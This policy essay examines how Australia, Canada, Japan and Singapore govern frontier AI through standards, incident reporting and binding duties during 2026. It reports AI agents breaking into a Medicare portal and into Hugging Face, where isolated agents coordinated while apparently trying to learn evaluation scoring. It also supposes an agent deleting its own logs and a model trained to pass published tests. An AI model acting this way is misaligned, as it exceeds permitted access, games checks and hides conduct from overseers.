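Governments can set conditions on the AI they buy without passing a new law. Japan's June 2026 guideline for purchases of generative AI requires suppliers to complete check sheets and verify a system before its release. They must verify it again after a major update to the model, which addresses a weakness of yearly certification. The requirements apply only to companies that sell to the Japanese government. Leicht does not object to conditions like these, which require evidence whatever the model's country of origin, but warns against favouring domestic suppliers.

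A tender that only required an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would do little, because OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic already have one. A health department would learn more by asking for the results of specified tests on the exact version of the AI system it is buying. If several governments asked for the same tests, developers would have a stronger reason to run them.

Data centres may become more useful for oversight in future. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that auditors receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres use their chips. In one version, the auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't solve its puzzle in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. Governments could also deny advanced chips to companies that refuse oversight.

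These are proposals, and a middle power could adopt only some of them on its own. Approval for a data centre in New South Wales, for example, could depend on the developer reporting any large training run there. But the developer could still train its models in Texas and use the Australian site only to answer customers' questions. Cutting off chips would require the cooperation of the countries that control their supply, above all the United States.

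Testing partnerships give governments the earliest view of a model. Public institutes in Britain, Japan and Canada evaluate models, and developers take part by agreement. Singapore's 2023 national strategy also commits its government to testing frontier models. But Britain's institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. Schwab and colleagues cite outside evaluators who say their access is inconsistent and they get days rather than weeks for testing.

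These tests have no power behind them, but Schwab and colleagues think each country can fix that without waiting for an international agreement. Australia, for example, could let a regulator suspend a model's sale when the country's institute finds a serious danger. Developers that submit models voluntarily might then stop, to avoid a suspension, so the government would have to make testing compulsory at the same time.

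## 2026: AI incidents test how fast governments can respond

In September 2026 OpenAI told the Australian government that one of its AI agents had broken into a government health portal in June. OpenAI was using the agent internally to research medical spending. Australia had spent seven years publishing voluntary guidance on AI and adopting international standards, but none of those documents required OpenAI to report the breach by a particular date.

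### The Medicare breach

The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, carried out the attack between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian time on 19 June. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a statistics agency, then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that belongs to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent retrieved both public and non-public data.

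OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it reported a "security vulnerability" to Services Australia by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, deleted data or kept its access. Services Australia's staff found the message the next afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September.

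| Period | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Nobody, as far as the documents show |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | OpenAI and, once staff had read the email, Services Australia |
| Total | 92 | |

The documents show only that OpenAI knew by 12 August, so the company may have known for longer than 29 days. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reported that officials were furious about the delay. Their anger was fair, but the government was responsible for the last nine days. Most of the delay came before anyone had noticed the breach, and a reporting deadline would not have shortened that part. If a law had required OpenAI to report within 72 hours of finding out, Services Australia would have had the email by 15 August, 57 days after the breach instead of 83.

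Once ministers knew, they moved quickly. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported on 29 September that the government had ordered departments to review the security of outdated computer systems. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in early October and described new internal controls on rogue agents.

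The government also ordered an inquiry. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, found the "timeliness and method of disclosure" inadequate. It also criticised the government. Australia had tested its procedures for malicious cyberattacks, but had not designed them for an intrusion with no criminal or hostile state behind it. Officials were unsure whether this was a new kind of incident, so they did not consider its wider implications early on.

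*Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the government backed all eighteen of the review's recommendations. One asks the government to consider mandatory AI safety reporting with time limits, including for "misaligned behaviour", meaning conduct that a system's developer did not intend. Others ask it to explore staff exchanges with developers and to keep encouraging them to set up research and safety work in Australia, so that it has more leverage. Officials who have worked inside a laboratory would understand these systems much better, but the government would be seeking favours from the companies it was about to regulate.

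### Whether any voluntary rule required notice

Several voluntary documents were relevant to the breach. Australia's *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which replaced the ten guardrails in 2025, is for organisations that adopt AI in their work, so it was of little use against an experiment inside a foreign laboratory.

ISO/IEC 42001 came closer, because OpenAI has a certificate that covers its products and models. The certificate probably does not cover an unreleased agent in a research run. Even if it does, control A.8.4 requires only a plan for telling users about incidents, and Services Australia was not a user. Control A.8.5 requires a company to determine and document its obligations to report information to other interested parties, but the company has none to document if no law or contract creates them. OpenAI could have waited 83 days to send the email, or never sent it, and still conformed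 to the standard.

The international promises were more relevant but vague. The Hiroshima code of conduct calls for developers to work towards reporting incidents to governments and others, but it sets no deadline and names no office to receive the reports. The Seoul commitments of 2024 call for companies to share sensitive details with trusted bodies, including their home governments, which for OpenAI means the US government.

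OpenAI's email looked like an ordinary vulnerability report, in which a researcher privately warns the owner of a system about a flaw. An international standard, ISO/IEC 29147, helps organisations receive such reports and act on them. But the practice is designed for finders who have only noticed a flaw. Here the finder's own software had already used the flaw to get in, and an email about a "vulnerability" in a public inbox did little to convey that.

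Australian law had deadlines for neighbouring problems:

- Organisations covered by the Privacy Act should assess a suspected data breach within 30 days and then give notice as soon as practicable, as the law firm JWS (2024) explains. The duty falls on whoever holds the personal information, and OpenAI found no sign that its agent had reached any. Its 29 days would also have fitted inside that assessment period.
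- Since May 2025, businesses with a turnover of A$3 million or more have had to report ransomware payments, according to Australian Industry Group's *mandatory ransomware payment reporting* (2025). They have 72 hours. Carrick Triage, the invented Adelaide firm that sorts hospital referrals, would probably have to report if it paid a criminal to unlock its files. OpenAI had no such duty when its agent broke into a government server.

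Rules elsewhere are stricter. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they know their model was involved. California's law allows fifteen days for a critical safety incident. Counting from 12 August, those deadlines would have fallen on 17 and 27 August. It is unclear whether the Medicare breach was serious enough to meet either definition. The reports would also have gone to EU and Californian authorities, which have no duty to tell Australia. For Australia, companies still decide how, when and what to report, as Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script*.

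### Hugging Face and Tumbler Ridge

In July, before OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach, a larger group of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. If OpenAI had noticed the June breach when it happened, it would have had several weeks' warning that its agents could break into outside systems.

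Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that future incidents may not have to be reported. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. If an AI agent gets into a hospital network but does nothing there, the incident may not qualify, although regulators would badly want to know about it.

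The Canadian case is much graver and concerns a person's conduct. On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in and around a school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for violent content. Staff discussed telling the police, but the company concluded that the account did not meet its threshold for a referral, a credible and imminent risk of serious harm. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting.

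Critics of voluntary industry standards cite Tumbler Ridge because OpenAI wrote the threshold for alerting the police, applied it and was accountable to nobody for the result. The company had not signed Canada's voluntary code, which contains no commitment to alert the police. Nobody can know whether a call in June would have prevented the killings eight months later. A lower threshold would also give the police the private conversations of many people who pose no danger. Legislatures usually decide how to balance public safety and privacy, but OpenAI, a San Francisco company, made this decision for Canada.

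### How long a standard takes

SC 42 began work on ISO/IEC 42001 in 2020 and published it in December 2023, between three and four years later. In that time OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, ChatGPT in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic released two generations of its Claude models in 2023, and Google announced Gemini twelve days before the standard came out. Thirteen months after the standard was published, OpenAI released Operator, its first agent that could use websites on a customer's behalf.

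On the normal route, the ballots and comment periods take 38 weeks, not counting time for writing and revision. The table compares the ISO routes with the 92 days between the Medicare breach and the first notice to the prime minister's office.

| Route | Time | Multiple of the 92 days |
|---|---|---|
| Normal route, ballots and comments only | 38 weeks | 2.9 |
| Current limit for reaching the approval stage | 36 months | 12 |
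| The same limit with the longest extension | 48 months | 16 |
| Shortest of SC 42's former tracks, to publication | 18 months | 6 |
| Adoption of a finished outside text, votes only | 16 weeks | 1.2 |
| Technical specification, final ballot only | 8 weeks | 0.6 |

Only the last route is shorter than the Medicare delay, and its length doesn't include the time a working group needs to write the specification. No committee could produce a standard in response to an incident before the incident ended.

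Speed of response is a harsh test for standards, because they are supposed to be ready before an emergency. How well the text ages matters more than how fast the committee works. ISO/IEC 42001 has aged fairly well in one respect, because it requires companies to repeat their risk assessments when something significant changes, and this applies to agents as well as chatbots. It has lasted because it is general, but for the same reason it contains nothing about agents that break into other people's computers. A detailed test method would give more specific guidance but go out of date sooner. Singapore's proposed testing standard may not appear until 2029, so its drafters will have to guess what several generations of models will be like.

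### Detecting, notifying, halting and learning

Suppose something worse than the Medicare breach happens. An agent in an American laboratory copies itself onto outside computers, including servers in an Adelaide hospital that run Carrick's software, and the emergency department loses its records. Somebody has to detect the agent, warn the people in danger, stop it and learn from what happened. A standard can prepare people for parts of all four tasks, but some of the work requires legal powers.

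The developer is best placed to detect the agent, since it holds the logs. A standard can specify which actions to log, how to search the logs and which patterns should raise an alarm, such as an agent contacting a server that its task does not require. OpenAI found the June breach only when it reviewed old runs, so a shared rule on reviewing runs promptly might have saved weeks. Carrick and the hospital can also follow security standards that help them notice an intruder. But a standard will not be enough if a developer is unwilling to look or to share what it finds, and Australia's AI Safety Institute has no power to demand a laboratory's logs.

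Much of the work of notifying governments about an AI incident is clerical, and standards suit it well. The OECD has proposed a common framework for reporting AI incidents, with compatible items of information that each country can adapt. A standard could add a severity scale and a list of round-the-clock contacts in each country. With these in place, OpenAI's email would have gone to an office that could understand it, and Canberra might have saved most of its nine days. The 29 days before that are a different problem, because a company that has just discovered an embarrassing breach has reasons to keep quiet, finish its own inquiry or ask its lawyers. Only a legal deadline with a penalty gives it an equally strong reason to report.

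A standard can require a developer to build a way of shutting an agent down, practise using it and record how long it takes. But if the developer believes that the agent is harmless and the Australian government disagrees, the standard can't settle the dispute, so somebody needs authority to order a shutdown.

Australia's *Cyber Security Act 2024* already contains a model for such orders. It lets the government act when a smart device, such as an internet-connected camera, fails a mandatory security standard. The government can issue a compliance notice, then a notice to stop supplying the device, then a recall notice, and it can publicly name any company that ignores the recall. It can also have a device examined.

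The same arrangement could cover AI services sold in Australia, so that an official could order Carrick's supplier to suspend a dangerous model there. It would be less useful against the agent in the hospital, because a recall applies to products that a company has supplied, and this agent intruded from a machine in another country. Australia could order the hospital's own systems offline but would need American help to stop the agent at its source. If the developer had published the model for anyone to download, nobody could recall the copies.

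The international committee can put what people learn from an incident into the next edition of a standard. But first someone has to establish the facts, and the people who know them may prefer not to talk. The Australian Government created a Cyber Incident Review Board under the same 2024 Act, with guarantees of independence and a power to require documents. The Medicare review instead came from the prime minister's department, which is part of the government it was examining. The department still criticised the government, and nearly 100 pages of the government's correspondence became public in November because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked for them. But the public record of what happened inside OpenAI between June and September rests mostly on the company's own account.

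A country that relied wholly on standards would therefore be able to recognise the emergency, fill in the right form and call the right office, but it would depend on the developer to fill in the form too and then agree to stop.

### What 24 countries have in place

Most governments are in roughly that position, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026. The report assesses how prepared 24 countries, including Australia, Canada, Japan and Singapore, were to govern the most advanced AI. It answers 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, grouped into 22 indicators, using laws, official websites and other public documents. It then gives each country one of five grades on each indicator, and treats the top two as evidence of "relatively stable arrangements".

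| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Writing and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Responding to incidents and reviewing them | Around 40 per cent |
| Sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders | Fewer than 30 per cent |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Controlling deployment, including limits on what systems may do | About a fifth |

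About 16 of the 24 countries were well prepared to write standards, while about six were well prepared to hear about an incident in another country. Cross-border reporting matters most to middle powers, because the incidents that affect them may begin in a foreign laboratory. The report suggests public health as a model. In April 2026 the World Health Organization ran a multinational exercise to test how information and staff would move between countries in an outbreak.

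The grades measure what governments have put on paper more than how well it works. A country reaches the second-highest grade for standards if it has published a national AI standard, is a participating member of SC 42 and has taken one further step, such as setting up a certification scheme. A word-for-word copy of an ISO text counts as a national standard. For incident reporting, the researchers ignored general cybersecurity rules, so Australia's law on ransomware payments did not count. A "no" means only that they found no evidence in the sources they searched.

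They stopped updating their records of laws and institutions on 31 August. By then OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach, but the Australian government had not yet heard of it.

The report's three leaders came from Renmin University of China, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the University of Cambridge, but its writing group came entirely from Chinese institutions and the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. The listed experts and contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, which build AI models, as well as BSI and the French group SaferAI. China is one of the 24 countries assessed, and the report recommends more international coordination through forums that include the World Internet Conference.

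None of this makes the finding on incident reporting wrong. Schwab and colleagues found similar gaps in Canada and Japan, in a sample that left out China and the United States. Comparisons between countries call for more caution, and the report does not use them to rank countries.

### The defence of standards

Defenders of standards can reply that laws are slower. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for recruitment software are now due to start in December 2027, six years and eight months later. SC 42 produced ISO/IEC 42001 in about half that time. Canada's bill lapsed after two and a half years. Australia expects to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, at least six months after the breach that renewed the push for it.

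Parliaments can move faster when they are frightened. After a gunman livestreamed the murder of worshippers in Christchurch in March 2019, Australia's parliament took 20 days to pass a law that made internet companies liable for failing to remove such footage and required them to notify the police. That was faster than the 29 days OpenAI took to send an email, but lawyers and technology companies complained that the law was rushed and badly drafted.

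The better argument for the voluntary approach is that it includes much more than ISO standards, and some of its instruments are quick. Canada produced its code of conduct ten months after ChatGPT appeared. Japan's ministries issued another version of their *AI Guidelines for Business* in March 2026. Singapore published its framework for AI agents a year after OpenAI released Operator, while a full international standard started on the day of that release could still have been in committee two years later. The safety institutes can be even quicker. Their international network ran a joint test of agents in July 2025 and published points of agreement on automated testing the following February. METR, a private body, reported on the Hugging Face break-in within weeks.

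These instruments can also contribute to the slower ones. A technical specification can adopt a test method that an institute has already tried, and a regulator can refer to that specification without waiting for a full standard. A statute could set the duty to report and leave the reporting form, severity scale and test methods to documents that experts can update every few months.

But guidance was already available before the Medicare breach. Singapore had published its framework for agents five months earlier. The framework was addressed to organisations deploying agents, however, and OpenAI had not released the agent involved. Faster standards-setting would not have helped, because no middle power had any rule that required American laboratories to report internal incidents to it.

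## July to December 2026: Governments turn towards binding duties

Australia is preparing a rule of that kind. Albanese promised AI legislation on 15 July 2026, almost two months before his government learned of the Medicare breach, but the law he described was mainly about data centres. The government proposed safety conditions for frontier training in September and announced six duties for frontier developers on 10 November. By early December it had enacted none of these measures.

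### Australia's plan grows

In a July speech, Albanese set up the Office of AI in the prime minister's department to draft the Australian Standards for AI. ACS's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reports that the government expected to introduce a bill in early 2027, while CBA Newsroom's *PM says 'world-first' AI standards to become law within a year* (2026) reports that the standards would pass by early 2027. ACS's timetable looks more realistic, since the government was still preparing the law in December.

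Several smaller measures followed within weeks. The Attorney-General's Department lists consumer risks among the government's July safety priorities, including "surveillance pricing", in which a shop uses personal data to decide what to charge each customer. The department also reported that Australia's AI Safety Institute had begun testing frontier systems. Parliament appointed a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). Later that month Albanese was due to discuss the standards at National Cabinet, where the prime minister meets state and territory leaders. MLex's *Australian prime minister wants AI investment that maintains social license* (2026) reported that he wanted a single national framework. The states have a stake in this because New South Wales wrote about half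 of the Australian provisions on evaluating AI that Schwab and colleagues found.

*Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026) describes the result as a series of obligations with separate timetables. One starts on 10 December 2026. If Carrick Triage, the invented Adelaide firm, sells its referral software to a private clinic covered by the Privacy Act, the clinic will have to disclose in its privacy policy that a program helps decide which patients a doctor sees first. This applies even if a nurse checks each ranking.

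Neely also summarises the government's September consultation paper, which proposed rules for data centres of 30 megawatts or more and safety conditions, including incident reporting, for training frontier models. A 30-megawatt centre could train a model using 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure Schwab and colleagues used to identify frontier developers, in about five months. This estimate assumes about 21,000 chips, each drawing 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, and performing 3.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. But if the conditions applied only to training in Australia, they would not cover a laboratory that trained and ran its agents in Texas.

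### The six duties

The November plan avoids this gap by covering every frontier company that operates in Australia. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) lists the duties. The table applies them to Ostrander AI, a fictional American developer that rents its model to Carrick.

| Duty | What Ostrander might have to do | What the announcement leaves open |
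|---|---|---|
| Maintain security controls throughout development and deployment | Confine its agents during training and internal research as well as in public products | Which controls are enough |
| Identify and reduce major risks from its models | Find out whether a new model could attack a hospital network, and make that less likely | How much risk may remain |
| Tell the government about cybersecurity incidents | Report an agent that breaks into somebody else's server | The deadline, and whether other misbehaviour counts |
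| Allow independent assessment of its models | Give outside evaluators access | Who qualifies, how much access they get and whether a release must wait for them |
| Publish and maintain a safety and security framework | Set out its risk limits and who is responsible for them | Whether the regulator can reject a weak framework |
| Adapt as standards and rules change | Update its practices when the technology moves on | Who makes the changes |

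A new AI safety regulator would supervise the companies and could penalise those that failed to comply. The government has promised "significant" penalties but has announced no amounts, and South Korea's small fines show why the amounts matter. According to Xinhua, the eighteen review recommendations that the government accepted include one on criminal penalties for egregious breaches. The recommendation was only to consider such penalties, so accepting it does not commit the government to creating them.

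So's article begins by reporting, prematurely, that the government "has established" the regulator. The same article explains that the duties will go into the pending AI standards bill, and EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that the government had set no date for introducing it. Ostrander has no new duty until parliament passes the bill.

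How many companies the plan affects will depend on two phrases. The government defines frontier companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes. If the bill keeps that wording, a company could fall outside the definition once rivals overtake it, even though its model is as dangerous as before. A fixed threshold, like those in European and South Korean law, avoids this but covers more companies every year as computing gets cheaper. The other phrase is "operating in Australia". A Chinese developer that publishes a model for anyone to download, but has no Australian office or customers, may not count as operating there, even though an Australian hospital could run its model.

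### The September call

Albanese also signed an international appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It appeared on 21 September, signed by leaders from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission. The signatories included Mark Carney of Canada and Lawrence Wong of Singapore, but nobody from Japan. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the count had reached 21 countries by the next day.

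The leaders asked companies to develop safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked United Nations members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

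The leaders addressed their request for mandatory testing to companies, which cannot impose legal duties on themselves, so it is unclear who would make the testing mandatory. Australia can point to its November plan as an answer, while Singapore could sign the same wording without promising to legislate.

Canada has taken the idea of an international institution further. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Carney proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities that Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The Board cannot make law, but in 2015 it agreed that the world's largest banks should hold loss-absorbing funds worth at least 16 per cent of their risk-weighted assets from 2019, and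 national regulators then wrote minimums of this kind into their own rules.

A technology board could use the same method to agree on the limits that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks, and it could work faster than SC 42 because officials with regulatory powers would sit on it. But the Financial Stability Board includes the United States and the other governments that supervise the biggest banks, and leaders and aides told Zeff and colleagues that Washington was reluctant to address AI's risks. Without the United States, the new board could agree on a limit for frontier models but would depend on members' power over their own markets to apply it.

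### The Paris declaration

France hosted a meeting on AI security on 9 November, the day before Albanese announced the six duties. The declaration that came out of it has three parts:

- Governments, researchers and developers will create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Common technical standards and test methods will support it, and the signatories will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.
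- Everyone involved is accountable according to their role. Developers commit to disclosing what their models can do and to building ways of shutting them down, including during training and internal use.
- The signatories will share information about serious incidents, agree on how to classify them and protect whistleblowers.

The shutdown commitment is more relevant to the Medicare breach than most earlier promises because it covers models that a company uses only internally. The commitment on outside testing is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a developer that now gives evaluators a few days' access could keep doing so.

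Sources differ on whether Japan signed the Paris declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, including Canada but not Japan, and describes the declaration as open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published the next day, adds Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported on 11 November that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had not signed. Japan probably added its name after the meeting, and Ziegler may have used the first list. An official list from another signatory is better evidence than a news report, though a Japanese government document would settle the matter.

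| | September call | Paris declaration, list of 9 November | Paris declaration, list of 10 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Signed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Canada | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Japan | Not on the first list | Not listed | Signed |
| Singapore | Signed | Not listed | Not listed |

Of these four countries, only Canada is on all three lists. The country with the most advanced plans for binding duties did not sign in Paris, so a signature is a poor guide to what a government will do at home. The companies' signatures matter more in one respect, because the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that Google, Meta, China and the United States had not signed, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

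### Canada, Japan and Singapore at home

Canada published a national AI strategy in June 2026 and has proposed a digital regulator, but it is moving more slowly than Australia, which has a plan for frontier developers. In Paris, Canada committed to ensuring "strict compliance" with safety standards under the oversight of national authorities. It has an institute that evaluates advanced models, but no authority that could stop one. The proposed regulator could do so only if Parliament gives it that power, and the last bill that would have let a minister stop an AI system died in committee.

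Japan supports cooperation abroad while easing rules at home. Takaichi joined the Paris meeting online and called international cooperation essential, citing AI's use in cyberattacks and the loss of control over it. *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026) adds that Japan wants to host an AI summit soon. At home, the government drafted a revision of its national AI plan in June, six months after adopting the first version. In the draft, it promised to work more closely with foreign agencies and developers in response to models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*.

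The draft changed the plan that the AI Promotion Act requires, but not the Act itself. In late November, a government council began discussing which regulations hinder the use of AI and self-driving vehicles, with recommendations due around May 2027 (News On Japan, *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*). In the same week, *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026) reported that the government aims to rank behind only the United States and China in AI. None of these steps would add a penalty to the Act. It is therefore unclear how Japan would ensure that foreign developers comply with what it signed in Paris, since under its law the ministry can only ask them for information.

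Singapore's clearest public position is Wong's signature on the September call. When Schwab and colleagues finished their search in July, Singapore did not require developers to have their models evaluated, and the call does not oblige it to do so. Singapore's main contribution is still technical: the AI Verify kit, its voluntary framework for agents and the testing standard it proposed to SC 42. That work could become more valuable if other countries write binding duties, because their regulators will need test methods and Singapore already has some.

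### What the law would still need from standards

Australia's fourth duty, on independent assessment, is short and leaves much unsettled, such as how much testing is enough. Suppose an evaluator has to find out whether Ostrander's newest agent will break into computers without permission. The evaluator runs it 100 times in a simulated network, and it never breaks in. An agent that broke in 3 per cent of the time would still pass this test about one time in twenty. To rule out a rate above 0.1 per cent with the same confidence, the evaluator needs about 3,000 clean runs. Even then, if customers started the agent 50,000 times a day, a rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 50 break-ins a day.

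A standard could specify how many runs are enough for a given claim, which version of the model to test, and how hard evaluators must try to provoke it. It should require separate results with and without the usual safeguards, because the agent that broke into the Medicare portal lacked them, and a test of the public product would have revealed little about it. SC 42 can settle these points better than a parliament, and laboratories in several countries could then produce comparable results. But Australia would still have to decide for itself how many break-ins are too many.

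Evaluators need standards too. ISO/IEC 42006 covers people who audit management systems, but an auditor who can tell whether a company keeps proper records may not know how to provoke an agent into attacking a server. ISO/IEC 17025 covers the competence and impartiality of testing laboratories in any field, and Australia's National Association of Testing Authorities already accredits laboratories against it. A supplement for AI could add the skills needed for adversarial testing, rules for handling dangerous results and limits on how much of an evaluator's income may come from the developer it tests.

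Middle powers could save a great deal by recognising each other's accredited evaluators. If Canada and Australia did so, Ostrander could have its agent tested once and submit the results in both countries. Otherwise each country would need its own specialists, who are scarce. But if a strict accreditation scheme started before enough evaluators had qualified, developers would be left waiting for tests the law required.

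A standard could supply common categories for incident reports. Suppose Ostrander's agent deletes entries from the company's own logs to hide a mistake. The agent has not broken into anyone's system, so this may not be a "cybersecurity incident" under Australia's third duty. It clearly is "misaligned behaviour", which the Medicare review wanted the government to consider covering, and the Paris signatories would probably call it an "AI control incident". With agreed definitions, Ostrander could file one report in Canberra, Brussels and Sacramento, and each regulator would know what the others had received. Parliament would still have to decide whether Ostrander must report the event, and by when.

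### Two ways to write the duty

The Paris signatories promised to comply with safety standards "established or recognized" by national authorities. A parliament can recognise another body's standard by naming it in law, or it can establish its own test in law. The Australian government has not announced which it will do.

If the law requires evaluation in accordance with ISO/IEC 42119-8, the standard that Singapore proposed, Australia could face the same delay as the EU, because the committee has not finished it. If ministers did not want to wait and named ISO/IEC 42001 instead, several large developers could show the certificates they already have, and the law would change nothing.

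The named standard could fail even once it was finished, because as proposed it would set no pass mark. Ostrander might run its agent 3,000 times as the text required, record 90 break-ins, report them accurately and so comply. The regulator would learn that the agent broke in on 3 per cent of runs but would have no legal ground to stop its release.

Now suppose that parliament sets its own test, which allows no more than three break-ins in 3,000 runs on 50 simulated networks that the regulator publishes. Ostrander's agent fails, as parliament intended. Ostrander then trains it on the published networks until it records only one break-in and passes. The agent still records 80 on networks it has never seen, but the test does not cover those networks. The regulator could keep its networks secret and replace them regularly, but it would then need permanent staff who can build realistic ones.

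A legal test can also become too strict. If the law limited a model's ability to find security flaws, instead of prohibiting it from using them without permission, every leading model might exceed the limit within two years. Hospitals and banks would by then be using those models to find flaws in their own systems, and the regulator would have to ban all the models or stop enforcing the limit. Ostrander might also face different networks in Australia and Europe, and a developer with a small Australian business might release its model in Australia last.

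The two designs have different weaknesses, so a law could combine them. Parliament would write the duty and the power to suspend a model into the Act. The regulator would set pass marks that it could change quickly, and would choose the test method until a dated edition of a consensus standard could supply one. This arrangement depends on a regulator that understands the tests, since a weak one would accept whatever method the developers preferred.

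Australia's sixth duty, to adapt as standards change, makes the choice more urgent. It could require developers to follow whatever the regulator publishes, or to follow new editions of an international standard automatically. Australian regulations normally cannot impose the second requirement unless parliament has allowed it in the Act. Members of parliament who want to keep control over the duty can check whether the bill gives that permission.

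### Objections to the plans

The industry's public response has been mild so far. According to So, OpenAI told reporters that it would work with the government on drafting the legislation. The company had just broken into a government website, so it could hardly offer less, and helping to draft a law is also a good way to influence it.

The more serious worry is that the duties could deter investment. The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) describes the government as trying to punish poor safety without driving AI firms away. Ministers present the duties as a way to build trust and so attract investment, but a company deciding where to put a data centre may care more about electricity and copyright. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, supports the duties but thinks the regulator can be effective only if Australia joins the frontier supply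 chain. Arabia wants Australia to attract the computing used to train models and sees the country's copyright licensing arrangements as the main barrier.

This argument has some force. A regulator can inspect a large training centre in its territory, and the centre's owner has something to lose there. But a company that has promised billions in construction also gains influence over the government, and in July Albanese ruled out weakening copyright law. Arabia's condition is stronger than the evidence supports, because a country can make incident reporting a condition of selling AI services without hosting any training.

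In July the Opposition leader, Angus Taylor, criticised the Office of AI as "more bureaucracy" that would slow Australia's adoption of the technology. Greens senator David Shoebridge objected that the Office would have no statutory powers and called it "a single door in [the prime minister's] office" (SBS reported both reactions). The November plan partly addresses Shoebridge's objection, since the regulator would have powers of its own.

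Those who want stronger rules can still object that none of the six duties, as announced, requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. The reports also mention penalties but no power to suspend a model. Fines are imposed after the harm, so to prevent it parliament would have to add a power to order a shutdown.

Critics make a similar complaint about the international texts. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the Paris declaration is too weak, and Stanciuc reported that it sets no shared limits on risk. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, welcomed September's calls for coordination and added in *Statement* (2026) that the situation was urgent and required practical solutions. Both criticisms are fair, but declarations can still help a government that wants to legislate. Australia, for example, could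 quote OpenAI's promise to build shutdown mechanisms when it writes a duty to have them.

Disputes over the rest of the bill may be the most immediate danger to the Australian duties. The government plans to legislate for data centres, electricity, copyright and frontier safety together, and The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports disputes over the first three. Labor has no majority in the Senate, so it needs votes from the Greens, who want more protection, or from the Opposition, which wants less bureaucracy. Canada put its AI rules into a larger privacy bill in 2022 and lost both when the session ended. If Australian senators hold up the bill over copyright, they will also delay the duty to report intrusions.
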